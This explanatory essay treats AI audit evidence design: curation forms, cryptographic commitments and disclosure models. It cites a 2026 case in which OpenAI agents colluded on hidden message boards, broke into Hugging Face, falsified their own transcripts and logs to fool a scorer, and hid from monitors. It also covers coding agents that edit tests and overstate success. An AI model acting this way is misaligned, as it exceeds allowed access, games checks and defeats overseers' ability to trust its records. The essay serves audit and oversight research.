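# Designing audit evidence that the audited party cannot curate: commitments, provenance and readability

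## What an audit evidence package is and who can shape it

An audit evidence package is the set of logs, test results, documents and summaries that an outside examiner, the auditor, uses to judge whether a claim is true. The party being examined, usually a company, is the auditee. In artificial intelligence (AI), the claims tend to be about how a system behaves or how its developer controls it, for instance that a model refuses certain requests or that a person approves every email an AI agent sends. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party, who can then assure others that the stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard.

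The auditee usually produces most of the package. It runs the tests, keeps the logs and writes the summaries, so it has many chances to curate the evidence, which means shaping the auditor's conclusion through the choice, content or arrangement of that evidence. Accountants have long dealt with this problem. *AS 1105*, the evidence standard of the PCAOB, the US body that oversees auditors of public companies, counts as evidence both what supports and what contradicts management's assertions. It also requires the auditor to test the accuracy and completeness of information the company produced, or the controls behind it. AI auditing has few settled rules of this kind. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information. At the lower levels of the four AI Assurance Levels they propose,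 auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them.

### From an event to a published finding

A hypothetical case shows where a developer could curate the evidence. The developer says that its coding agent, an AI system that writes and repairs software with little supervision, tampers with tests in fewer than 1% of runs. Tests are small programs that check whether other code works, and an agent that cannot repair the code can still pass by changing the test. The developer offers 50,000 logged runs as evidence. Taken at face value, the package supports the claim if fewer than 500 of those runs show tampering.

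In run 31,207, for example, the agent has to repair a function that miscalculates dates. After three failed attempts, it opens the test file, replaces the expected answer with the wrong answer its code gives, and reports that all tests pass. Only the agent and the software around it are present for this event.

Next, the harness, which is the program that passes messages between the model and its tools, writes the log entry. The developer chose and configured the harness. The log shows the edit to the test if the harness saves every file change, but if it saves only the final message and the test result, run 31,207 is logged as a success and no later reader can recover what happened. A member of the developer's staff then selects runs for the package, usually with a filter written in a few minutes. Another employee, or another model, sorts the selected runs into "tampered" and "clean" and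 writes a summary with a single percentage at the top. The auditor reads the summary, opens some of the logs and drafts a finding. This fifth step is the first that the developer does not control, though the contract may give the developer a say in what the auditor publishes.

### The forms of curation

Suppose the agent ran 60,000 times in September and tampered in 900 of those runs, or 1.5%. The claim would then be false, but the developer could make it look true in several ways.

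In selection, the developer chooses which part of the evidence the auditor sees. For example, the package might include only runs that finished within a time limit. That leaves 50,000 runs with 400 cases of tampering, a rate of 0.8%. The 10,000 runs that timed out hold the other 500 cases, a rate of 5%, because an agent stuck on a hard task runs longer and is more likely to tamper with the test file. Even if the developer discloses the filter and every number in the package is right, it would be a mistake to read 0.8% as the rate for all runs. The PCAOB likewise bars auditors from projecting results to the entire population when they themselves picked the items for some special characteristic.

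Omission means that a record is missing even though the package's own description includes it. If the index lists the contents as "all runs in September", the absence of those same 10,000 logs is an omission. But the developer needs to omit only 304 tampered runs from the full 60,000, about half a percent of the records, to bring the rate under 1% (596 out of 59,696).

Alteration changes what a record contains. Relabelling 301 tampered runs as clean would be enough to bring the rate below 1%. Fabrication adds records of things that never happened, and it would take far more work here. To dilute the 900 real cases below 1%, the developer would have to invent more than 30,000 clean runs, about a hundred times as many records as an omission requires. Fabrication becomes the easier method when the claim is that something happened often, such as "we ran 50,000 safety tests". An auditor can therefore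 work out from the wording of a claim which kind of falsification would take the least effort, and check for that kind first.

Careful reading is a weak defence against any of this. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) took 115 records of AI agents at work and altered a copy of each by removing, rewriting or inventing a single unit. They asked AI models and people whether each record was genuine. One of the better models flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Human readers, deciding by majority vote with three to a record, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals.

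The remaining forms leave every record unchanged. Framing works through definitions, comparisons and emphasis. If the agent deleted a test in 360 of the 900 cases and rewrote an expected answer or marked a test to be skipped in the other 540, a developer that defines tampering as deletion can truthfully report a tampering rate of 0.6%. It can also lower the rate by including in the denominator runs on projects that have no tests.

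The developer can shape the evidence by choosing when it begins, ends or arrives. It can stop counting after a good week. It can close the package just before a new model replaces the one the logs describe, so that the finding is out of date when it appears. Or it can deliver the logs two days before the auditor's report is due.

A developer can bury evidence in volume instead of omitting it, by handing over everything without an index. At ten minutes a log, 50,000 logs would take one person more than 8,300 hours to read, about four years of full-time work. Run 31,207 is in the package, but nobody opens it. The PCAOB also has a rule that fits this case: more evidence of the same type cannot make up for evidence of poor quality.

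### Hashes, signatures, timestamps and commitments

Cryptography offers its most direct help against changes to a record after someone has fixed it. Four tools recur in nearly every proposal.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, the hash, which serves as a fingerprint. SHA-256, a common choice, gives 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same data always give the same hash, a change of one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two sets of data with the same hash. An auditor who holds the hash of a log from September can therefore recompute it in December and see whether the log is still the same, byte for byte. Two practical points matter here. The hash has to be out of the auditee's hands, since an auditee that keeps both log and hash can change one and recompute the other. And both sides need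 a fixed format: Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, warns that two systems may store the same event as different strings of bytes and so get different hashes for it. Designers often put the hash of each log entry into the next one, which makes a hash chain, so that a change to an early entry breaks every link after it. (Merkle trees and transparency logs extend this idea to large public records.)

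A signer creates a digital signature with a private key and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check it. Only the private key can produce a valid signature, so a valid signature on run 31,207 shows that a holder of the developer's private key signed exactly those bytes. This makes it hard for the developer to disown them later.

Neither a hash nor a signature proves when a document existed, because the auditee can set its own clock to any time. Proving that requires a trusted timestamp, in which an outside service signs the document's hash together with the current time. The idea goes back to a 1991 paper by Haber and Stornetta. In their scheme, as the textbook *Bitcoin and Cryptocurrency Technologies* explains, each certificate also contains a link to the previous document, so the service cannot quietly reorder its history. A timestamp proves only that the data existed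 by the stated time. The data may describe an event from months before, or one that never happened.

A commitment fixes a value now and lets its owner reveal it later. Rotem (2023), in *Topics in Cryptography (CS 355) Lecture #3*, compares it to a locked, opaque box: the sender hands over the box at once and the key afterwards. The usual recipe is

c = H(r || m)

where m is the data, r is a long random secret, || means "joined end to end" and H is a hash function. The auditee draws r, computes c and gives c to the auditor or publishes it. Later it reveals r and m, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare. The length of r has to be fixed in advance, or the auditee could shift the boundary between r and m and claim to have committed to something else.

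In the invented case, the developer might commit to its own count of tampered runs before the auditor starts counting. The auditor then counts without knowing the developer's figure, and the developer cannot change its figure to match the auditor's.

This works because the commitment is hiding and binding. Hiding means that an observer learns nothing useful about m from c. Binding means that the auditee cannot find a double opening, which is a second pair, r′ and m′ with m′ different from m, that gives the same c. Rotem bounds both risks in an idealised model that treats H as a truly random function. If r and the hash are each λ bits long, someone who computes q hashes can tell which of two messages c commits to with probability at most 1/2 + q/(2^λ − q), and can find a double opening with probability at most (q² + 1)/2^λ. With λ = 256 and q = 2^80, roughly a trillion trillion hashes, the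 advantage over random guessing is about 2^−176 and the chance of a double opening is about 2^−96.

The commitment hides m only because it includes r. Suppose a developer commits to a safety score between 0 and 1,000 but leaves r out, publishing only H(m). A rival can hash "0", "1", and so on up to "1000", and will match the published value within 1,001 guesses. This works because there are so few possible inputs, not because the hash function has failed. With a secret r of 256 random bits, the rival would have to guess r as well.

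New York City officials made this mistake when they tried to anonymise licence plate numbers by hashing them without a random string. Schneier (2014), in *Risks of Not Understanding a One-Way Function*, points out that it was trivially easy to hash every valid number and recover them all. Even a billion possibilities are too few to prevent this. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, notes that a laptop can hash every possible Social Security number in less time than it takes to get a cup of coffee.

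### Four properties that come apart

ISO's *Information and documentation* (2016), the international standard on records management, requires an authoritative record to have authenticity, reliability, integrity and useability. A reliable record is a full and accurate representation of the facts, so signing, chaining and timestamping a log are not enough to make it reliable. For audits of AI systems, it helps to treat fullness and accuracy separately because different methods secure them. Apart from the question of who wrote it, an auditor then has four properties to test in a package: fullness, accuracy, integrity and useability.

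Integrity means that a record has not changed since someone fixed its contents. Many agent systems lack even this. *Auditable Agents* (2026) found tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records in only two of the approaches it surveyed. A record with integrity can still be incomplete or false. Dai and colleagues gave a coding harness a hash chain over its own log, then made it write false entries. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs and inserted a sentence the model had never produced in another 14, and the chain verified in all 28.

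Completeness means that every record that should be in the package is in it. A hash chain cannot establish this, because an action that nobody logged leaves no gap in the chain, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) observes. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves the point by comparing two possible worlds. In the first, the agent did only what the log records, and all of it was allowed. In the second, the agent also did something forbidden that was never logged. The entries, hashes and signatures are identical in both worlds, so a rule that reads only the log cannot approve it in the first without also approving it in the second. Telling the two worlds apart requires evidence from outside the log. In one of Zhao's teaching examples, an agent's signed log lists three emails and passes verification, but the mail gateway, which other staff run, recorded four. *Agent Flight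 Recorder* (2026), a proposal for tamper-evident agent logs, explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal.

A package can also be complete but have little value as evidence. It might contain one entry for each of the 60,000 runs, a total that matches the developer's bill for computing time. But if the harness saved only the agent's own verdict on each run, and staff later relabelled 301 of the entries, the package would not be reliable evidence of what the agent did.

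Truth at capture means that the record was accurate when the harness or a person first wrote it. No later check can supply this accuracy. Abak (2026) stresses in *AIREP*, under the heading "Evidence is not truth", that anyone who holds a valid key can put a valid signature on a false report. Brömme describes the same weakness at an earlier step, where a compromised logging system could suppress the real message and anchor a harmless substitute, and every hash would match from then on. Conversely, a harness may record exactly what occurred, and someone may later delete or edit the entries.

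Intelligibility means that a competent reader can work out from the package what bears on the claim, within the time available. A clear two-page summary of runs that never took place is intelligible but has none of the other three properties. Fifty thousand accurate, complete and unaltered logs may have those three, but without an index a reader may not be able to find the relevant ones in time.

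### Honest auditees, and agents that write their own record

None of this requires bad faith. The engineer who left out the 10,000 timed-out runs may have regarded them as broken data, and such filters are routine in software testing. Tools can also lose data. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends several in one reply, the harness rejects the reply and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues ran it unmodified and found model tool calls missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model, though nothing in those records was false. Across several harnesses, 33 of the 365 unaltered records they checked had such gaps, and the records themselves gave no sign of which ones. An auditor who asks only whether the developer is honest will miss these gaps, so it is more useful to ask how the records were produced.

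An AI agent that reports on its own work is another source of curation within the auditee. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with logs of the work. They found that 162 of the reports (37%) contained at least one claim that the logs contradicted or did not support. In a separate set of 339 claims that users challenged and agents then retracted, the most common fault was overstated success (69%).

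*AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, found that the record did not support nine final reports, all of which claimed completion. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. One agent reported that two tasks had stayed at zero in every round, although its own log gave scores of 36 and 22 for one of them, and it left out four regressions it had recorded. In the invented case, errors in the same direction would not cancel out over 50,000 runs. If the developer's classifier uses the agent's closing message as input, run 31,207 counts as clean, and the developer can sign the resulting percentage in good faith. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) describes an audit built on self-reported logs as a narrative rather than evidence.

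Agents have tried to tamper with logs as well as writing flattering reports. In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents, each in a separate test environment, communicated through an unsanctioned message board during the incident in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that attempted log tampering was one of the ways they tried to trick the program that scored them.

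## An example from 2026: outside investigators at OpenAI

In August 2026 three outside researchers published an account of how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Nearly all their evidence came from OpenAI. Two of them, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. Their account explains how they obtained each set of data and what was wrong with it, so the case shows what an auditee can shape and what an outsider can check.

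The attack grew out of habits that OpenAI's agents had picked up in training. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were supposed to work in isolation began leaving each other notes in May in Artifactory, a shared store of software packages. OpenAI rebuilt the store in early July after an outage, which wiped the notes. It then restarted ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a target program through a specified flaw. Some tasks were probably impossible, and on 8 July agents stuck on them set up a new message board. Within hours they could produce correct answers without solving anything. But they expected the scoring program to check how they had got the answers, and went looking for information about it. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face and ran their own code on its servers until the company shut them out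 on 13 July. Agents also broke further into OpenAI's research systems, until a security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to find out what had happened.

### The terms

OpenAI and the investigators reached an agreement on 29 July. It covered seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. Everything else was out of scope, including the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in, and the company's own investigation and planned remedies. Nor could the investigators examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

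OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose 26 June because an agent gained administrator access to the package store that day, and 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then. This period left out the message boards that agents had used since May and the last six days of the break-in at OpenAI itself. Within the agreed period, the investigators had little evidence from before 7 July because rebuilding the store had destroyed the earlier message board. They saw one transcript from those first days, and for the rest they had OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps.

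The first visit was planned for two days. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, for a total of six days, and they spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not query the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not repeat a task to see whether the model would behave the same way again.

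METR had recently proposed that, for a thorough investigation, outside researchers should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Such work could take weeks or months, though METR said a narrower first inquiry could establish basic facts sooner. The investigators at OpenAI got interviews and eventually nearly complete transcripts, but they did not get access to the main model or its training data.

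OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could publish the scope and general terms of the work. It could redact any other non-public information. The investigators' private report to the company contained more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty of these into the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made edits in response. The published report opens with a statement that, except where the text notes it, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions.

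### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

A transcript records one agent's run, including its actions, their results, and its chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and a partial reconstruction of the message board. After they asked for more, OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and a dump of about 1.2 million entries from the board, which arrived late on the last day of the visit. Most entries were fragments of files. Once the investigators had pieced them together, the dump contained more than 70,000 messages and files.

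OpenAI had assembled the roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as Hugging Face's web address or the names of vulnerabilities the agents had used. Such a search finds activity that the searcher already knows about. An agent that only coordinated others, or that helped prepare for the intrusion in a way OpenAI had not yet noticed, might never have used any of these terms.

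In their first draft, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they did not know how OpenAI had built the dataset. On 3 August they proposed a broader dataset and offered to continue without it if they could describe the gap in their report. OpenAI accepted, saying the complete data would take substantial extra time to reconstruct.

On the second visit, the investigators measured the gap by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and searching the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators traced only three of those. OpenAI searched more closely and found six. It then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages about the attack, traced 25% of them, and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. Given sampling error,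 three matches out of 15 could come from transcripts that held anywhere from about 4% to 48% of the messages. The larger sample narrows that range to about 20% to 30%.

So the first selection had left out more than two-thirds of the activity the investigators had come to study. Nothing suggests that OpenAI meant to hide this activity, and OpenAI's own replication confirmed the shortfall. But no one could have detected the omission from the 285 transcripts alone.

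For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler rule. It searched the two involved models' ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July for the location of the main message board and handed over every match. The search found 1,196 transcripts. Some of these were already in the earlier set, so the total came to about 1,300. The rule selects transcripts regardless of what an agent did once it reached the board, so it does not depend on anyone's theory of the attack.

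The transcripts still lacked the times of individual actions, which matter when an auditor wants to know whether an agent read an instruction before or after it acted. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct these times with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the current time, for example by asking its computer for the date. They tested the method on about 139,000 known times. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, though the worst error was about nine hours. However, the test overrepresented stretches of a transcript with many known times.

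### Tracing 100 messages

The investigators repeated their test of completeness on the larger set. When an agent posted a message, the package store kept the message and OpenAI's logging system kept the agent's transcript. If a transcript was missing from the set, the agent's messages would still be on the board but could not be matched to an author. The share of unmatched messages in a random sample therefore gives an estimate of how much is missing.

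The investigators sampled 100 messages from 7 to 13 July, leaving out file fragments. For 93, they found the exact action that had written the message. For six more, they could identify only an agent in the set that had probably written the message or a script that posted it. In some of these cases the transcript broke off too early, and in others the agent's container, the isolated environment in which it ran, had reset and erased part of the record. The remaining message had no author in the set.

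Greenblatt concludes that the agents in the set produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, but that the transcripts captured only a little over 90% because of the missing stretches. The sample supports both figures, though it supports the first less firmly than "well over 95%" suggests. If the agents in the set had written exactly 95% of the messages, a sample of 100 would still have produced 99 or more matches about 4% of the time.

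A separate calculation put the loss from container resets at 7.5% of the agents' running time. The investigators thought this overstated the lost activity and lowered the estimate to 3–4%. OpenAI redacted their reasons to protect its intellectual property, so readers have to take the correction on trust, although it is consistent with the tracing result.

The method could fail to detect missing records no matter which messages were sampled. OpenAI supplied both the board and the transcripts, so if someone had deleted an agent from both, no message would have remained to trace. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no evidence to the contrary. Agents also communicated elsewhere, such as through files on outside services, and tracing messages from one board cannot measure how much of that communication is missing. OpenAI estimated that the main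 board held at least 95% of the agents' unsanctioned communication through the package store. The investigators found this estimate plausible but did not examine it carefully.

A sample of 100 runs is also much more likely to reveal a large gap in the logs than a small gap that the developer has chosen carefully. Suppose the auditor of the invented coding agent, which had 60,000 runs in September, draws 100 runs at random from the computing provider's bills and asks for the log of each. If the developer has left out the 10,000 runs that timed out, about 17 of the 100 logs will be missing. If it has removed only the 304 tampered runs needed to bring the rate below 1%, the auditor has about a 60% chance of finding all 100 logs in place.

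The fuller data changed what the investigators could report. They learned only on the third visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their own transcripts. They also discovered that "PHASEONE" was the name of an agent, not a stage in one of the agents' projects as they had thought. An agent with that name had directed much of the work on cheating. The investigators found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked, whereas early accounts such as The Decoder's had described the attack as an attempt to steal test solutions.

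### Transcripts that agents had falsified

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained false entries that the agents had planted. These entries showed a command or result that differed from what the system had done. Every case the investigators found was a small experiment and easy to recognise. In one, the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST" where a command should have printed "REAL".

The agents' written reasoning showed that they hoped to deceive the scoring program, which never read the transcripts in OpenAI's version of the test. Their motive matters little to an auditor, because the investigators were reading the same transcripts. A hash chain would not have helped, because the entries were already false when they were recorded.

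The figure of 96 is a minimum. The investigators had an AI model read every transcript for signs of tampering, and it missed several cases, including one by the agent that had founded the board. More skilful falsification would be designed to be harder to detect. Greenblatt argues that such falsification is nonetheless unlikely, because there is a wide gap between crude tests and a forgery that leaves no trace, and one would expect to see some attempts in between. That argument is reasonable for the transcripts from 7 to 13 July but weaker for the message board, which OpenAI copied on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to a cluster that ran the package store. The investigators had no transcripts from that break-in and could not check whether those agents had edited or deleted messages.

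Agents also tried to erase records of their actions by editing log files they could reach. The edits did not affect OpenAI's transcripts, which a different mechanism produced. This is a good reason to place the recorder beyond the agent's reach.

### AI agents as analysts

According to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, the transcripts contained roughly as much text as 10,000 typical novels. The three investigators could not read that much in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI, the auditee, thus supplied both the evidence and the tool used to analyze it. It also provided, free of charge, the credits they used, worth about $400,000, and raised the limit on how much text they could process per minute from 40 million tokens (short pieces of text) to 400 million by the last visit.

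The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators had the agents search all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, but did not have time to absorb much of the analysis for three of the twelve. Important findings were therefore buried in the reports meant to make the transcripts readable, as well as in the transcripts themselves.

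Some errors went unnoticed for a while. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analysis agent did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have been too harsh because the attacker had approval from "the board", meaning the message board where the other attackers were posting.

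The investigators also could not rule out a worse possibility, that Sol had lied in its analysis or presented a misleading picture. Sol had run about 5% of the agents in the attack and had cooperated with other agents in activity that it knew to be unwanted. The investigators noticed no lies, but they were not confident that they would have caught one.

These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. A person can check a traced message by opening the transcript at the place the analysis agent gives. It is much harder to check that something is absent, as with the reassuring finding that agents only rarely seemed motivated to evade detection by people. That finding depends on a search by Sol, which was known to favour charitable interpretations. The investigators could have run an open-weight model from another developer on OpenAI's premises, which might have provided a second reading.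 Albergotti quotes Greenblatt as having called the work, half in jest, a "slop-vestigation". Still, it is hard to dispute the investigators' view that they could not have done the job in the time available without AI.

### Two judgements of the exercise

The investigators thanked OpenAI and wrote that the exercise "sets an excellent precedent" for outside investigation of such incidents. They had reason to praise it, since OpenAI brought them in while its own inquiry was still under way, gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and provided more data after they showed that the first set was incomplete. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's own 37-page technical report included neither the prompt its researchers had used nor any of the messages agents had left for one another. The 91-page outside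 report quoted dozens of those messages, so the public also gained raw evidence.

They were also open about their incentives. METR took no payment, but its work depends on good relations with AI companies. In a footnote, the investigators say they knew they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their substantive conclusions.

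OpenAI described the work as an "independent investigation" in its public post and, in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, as a third-party assessment that had informed its own analysis. Critics objected to the word "independent". Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, thought OpenAI's terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. Wildeford compared it to a plane crash inquiry in which someone has already destroyed the wreckage and the investigators have a few days to read thousands of pages of logs. Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to OpenAI that he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope". David Krueger, who teaches at the University of Montreal, said that METR has access only at OpenAI's discretion and must weigh how much scrutiny it can apply without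 losing that access. He wanted dozens of investigators from organisations with no such relationship to protect, with as much time and access as they needed.

Within two weeks of publication, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a little-used German programming wiki as a message board. OpenAI confirmed this only afterwards. Researchers who studied the site found that agents had made more than 15,000 edits over roughly two months, sharing ways to cheat and to hide from human monitors. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks, and OpenAI replied that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents. The discovery gave a concrete reason to worry about the investigation's scope. The investigators had recorded in a footnote that OpenAI researchers told them of improvised message boards dating back to at least May, but they did not pursue the question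 of a wider pattern because their terms excluded it.

The critics Nolan quotes are right to object that OpenAI chose the questions. The investigators reached their own conclusions, but OpenAI set the dates and the excluded subjects, reviewed the text before publication and could have declined to invite them back. The critics do not dispute the findings about 7 to 13 July, which rest on nearly complete data.

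### Design steps that would have helped

Better design could have closed many of the gaps without anyone having to assume bad faith. Terms agreed before the incident would probably have helped most, because better checks could not have answered questions that the investigators were not allowed to ask.

| Design step | Gap in this case | Form of curation addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Agree in advance what evidence the developer owes and what a gap means | OpenAI set the dates and exclusions afterwards, and almost nothing survived from the first message board | Selection, omission, timing |
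| Register models, tests and runs before they start | The investigators had to estimate from a message board how many transcripts were missing | Omission |
| Record events beyond the agents' reach, and lodge commitments with an outsider as the log grows | Agents planted false entries, and the copy of the board postdated their administrator access | Alteration |
| Prove where records came from and which model produced them | OpenAI's word was the main assurance that the transcripts were unredacted | Alteration, fabrication |
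| Let the auditor choose what to examine | The keyword search captured about 30% of the attack activity | Selection |
| Show what each redaction removed and why | Readers could not check why the estimated loss fell from 7.5% to 3–4% | Selection, framing |
| Index the evidence and link it to each claim | Three people faced about 1,300 very long transcripts and over a thousand pages of AI analysis | Burying |

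## Agreeing in advance what evidence is owed and what a gap means

The auditor and the auditee should settle what evidence the auditee owes before either knows what it will show. Once the results are in, the auditee knows which records would hurt it and can bargain to exclude them. A sound agreement includes an inventory of the evidence, a scope that the auditor can widen, direct access to staff, and a stated consequence for each item the auditee does not provide. Economists have studied a simpler version of this problem since about 1980. In their models, someone who wants to make a good impression holds evidence and may withhold it but may not lie. The models show why an auditor needs the inventory, and experiments suggest why the consequences should be in writing.

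### When silence is bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist who sells apples in closed boxes that hold up to 100. The seller may not lie about the number of apples but need not mention it. If the seller keeps quiet, a buyer can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have earned more by promising "at least three". A seller who promises at least six must have exactly six, because one with seven would have promised at least seven. Buyers therefore assume the lowest number consistent with what the seller has said, and the seller does best to disclose the true number.

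The same reasoning applies to a test result that is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 (the worst) to 1 (the best). Suppose every auditee withholds its result, so the auditor assumes the average, 0.5. Every auditee with a result above 0.5 then gains by disclosing it. The results still withheld now average 0.25, so auditees above 0.25 disclose too. This process, which economists call unravelling, halves the average at each step until only an auditee with the worst possible result has no reason to disclose.

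The argument depends on several premises, any of which can fail in an audit. One is that the auditor can verify whatever the auditee discloses. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to check. "Our agent rarely tampers with tests" is similarly vague. An auditor could more easily check a count of runs in which the agent edited a test file, provided with the logs.

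Disclosure must also cost the auditee nothing, and both parties must agree on which results are good. The auditor must draw the sceptical conclusion, and the auditee must expect this. The auditor must also know that the auditee has the evidence. In Grossman's example, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples in the box. If the seller might not have counted them, an unlabelled box could hold any number.

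Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result in the same year with a salesman who can conceal any piece of data about a product but cannot misreport it. In an equilibrium of this game, neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour. Some equilibria are uninformative. If the buyer ignores every report, the salesman has no reason to say anything useful. Milgrom therefore requires the buyer to draw a conclusion from any report, given the salesman's motives, and to buy accordingly. In every equilibrium that meets this condition, called a sequential equilibrium, the salesman conceals nothing that matters to the buyer. Milgrom acknowledged that this takes verification to an extreme, because the buyer can in effect check the statement "I have reported everything I know". An auditor would have to check that the evidence is complete, which signatures and hash chains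 cannot show.

Milgrom also considered a buyer with time to look at only k of the N pieces of data. The salesman shows the k most favourable, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. In the invented case, a developer that could pick 100 logs for the auditor to read would pick 100 clean ones. It could find them whether its agent tampered in 1% of runs or in 90%, so the auditor would learn almost nothing about the claim.

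### When the evidence may not exist

Four years later, Dye asked in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) why managers keep quiet even when disclosure would not harm the business. In Dye's model, investors do not know whether the manager has any information, and a manager who has none cannot prove it. A manager with bad news can therefore pass for one with no news.

The uniform case from 0 to 1 shows how much this helps an auditee. Let p be the chance that no result exists, and let y be the value that the auditor assigns when nothing arrives. An auditee with a result above y discloses it, and one with a result below y keeps quiet. The auditor may therefore receive nothing for either of two reasons. With probability p there is no result, and the best guess at what a test would have shown is the average, 1/2. With probability (1 − p)y there is a result below y, and such results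 average y/2. The auditor's value has to be the weighted average of the two:

y = [p × 1/2 + (1 − p)y × y/2] / [p + (1 − p)y]

Multiplying out gives (1 − p)y² + 2py − p = 0, and the positive solution is

y = √p / (1 + √p)

The total chance that the auditor receives nothing comes to √p, which makes the other columns of this table easy to work out.

| Chance p that no result exists | Auditee withholds results below | Auditor receives nothing | Share of those silences that hide a result |
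|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% of the time | 29% |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.001 | 0.03 | 3% | 97% |

An inventory works by lowering p, the probability the auditor assigns to the developer having no result to show. If the auditor thinks it as likely as not that the developer never ran a certain test (p = 0.5), the developer can safely hide the worst 41% of possible results. If both sides have signed a list that includes the test, the auditor has little doubt that a result exists, and the developer can hide far less. Fewer developers then stay silent, and those who do are more likely to be hiding something. At p = 0.5, most silent developers have nothing to show, while at p = 0.01, nine out of ten are hiding a result.

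Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, proves that the threshold rises with p for continuous distributions in general, not only the uniform one. Jiang (2025), in *Module 4*, explains that a lower p leaves investors less reason to give a silent firm the benefit of the doubt. In the uniform case, the square root means that even a small doubt has a large effect. A 1% chance that the evidence does not exist is enough to let a party withhold the worst 9% of results, and halving that 9% requires cutting the chance to about a quarter of its size. A vague entry such as "relevant safety tests" therefore does little good, and the inventory should identify each test or run by name or number.

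Logs are harder to handle than a single result because the auditor may also not know how many there are. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) reviews models in which the sender has many good or bad signals and may show any subset of them. Unravelling fails in these models too if the receiver does not know how much evidence the sender has and the sender cannot prove that there is no more.

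In Dye's model, p is a matter of chance, but an auditee can raise it. For example, a developer might decide not to run an awkward test, or set its logs to delete themselves after 30 days. The developer would benefit from doing this if the inventory listed only what exists on the day of signing. The agreement must therefore require the developer to create certain records and keep them until a stated date.

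An auditor can sometimes detect withholding after the fact. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, describe managers who stay silent until investors learn bad news from another source, then disclose information showing that things are less bad than investors feared. Such managers probably had the information all along. Likewise, if a customer reports that the coding agent tampers in 4% of runs and the developer replies the next day with a month-old analysis showing 2%, the auditor should ask why the analysis was not in the package.

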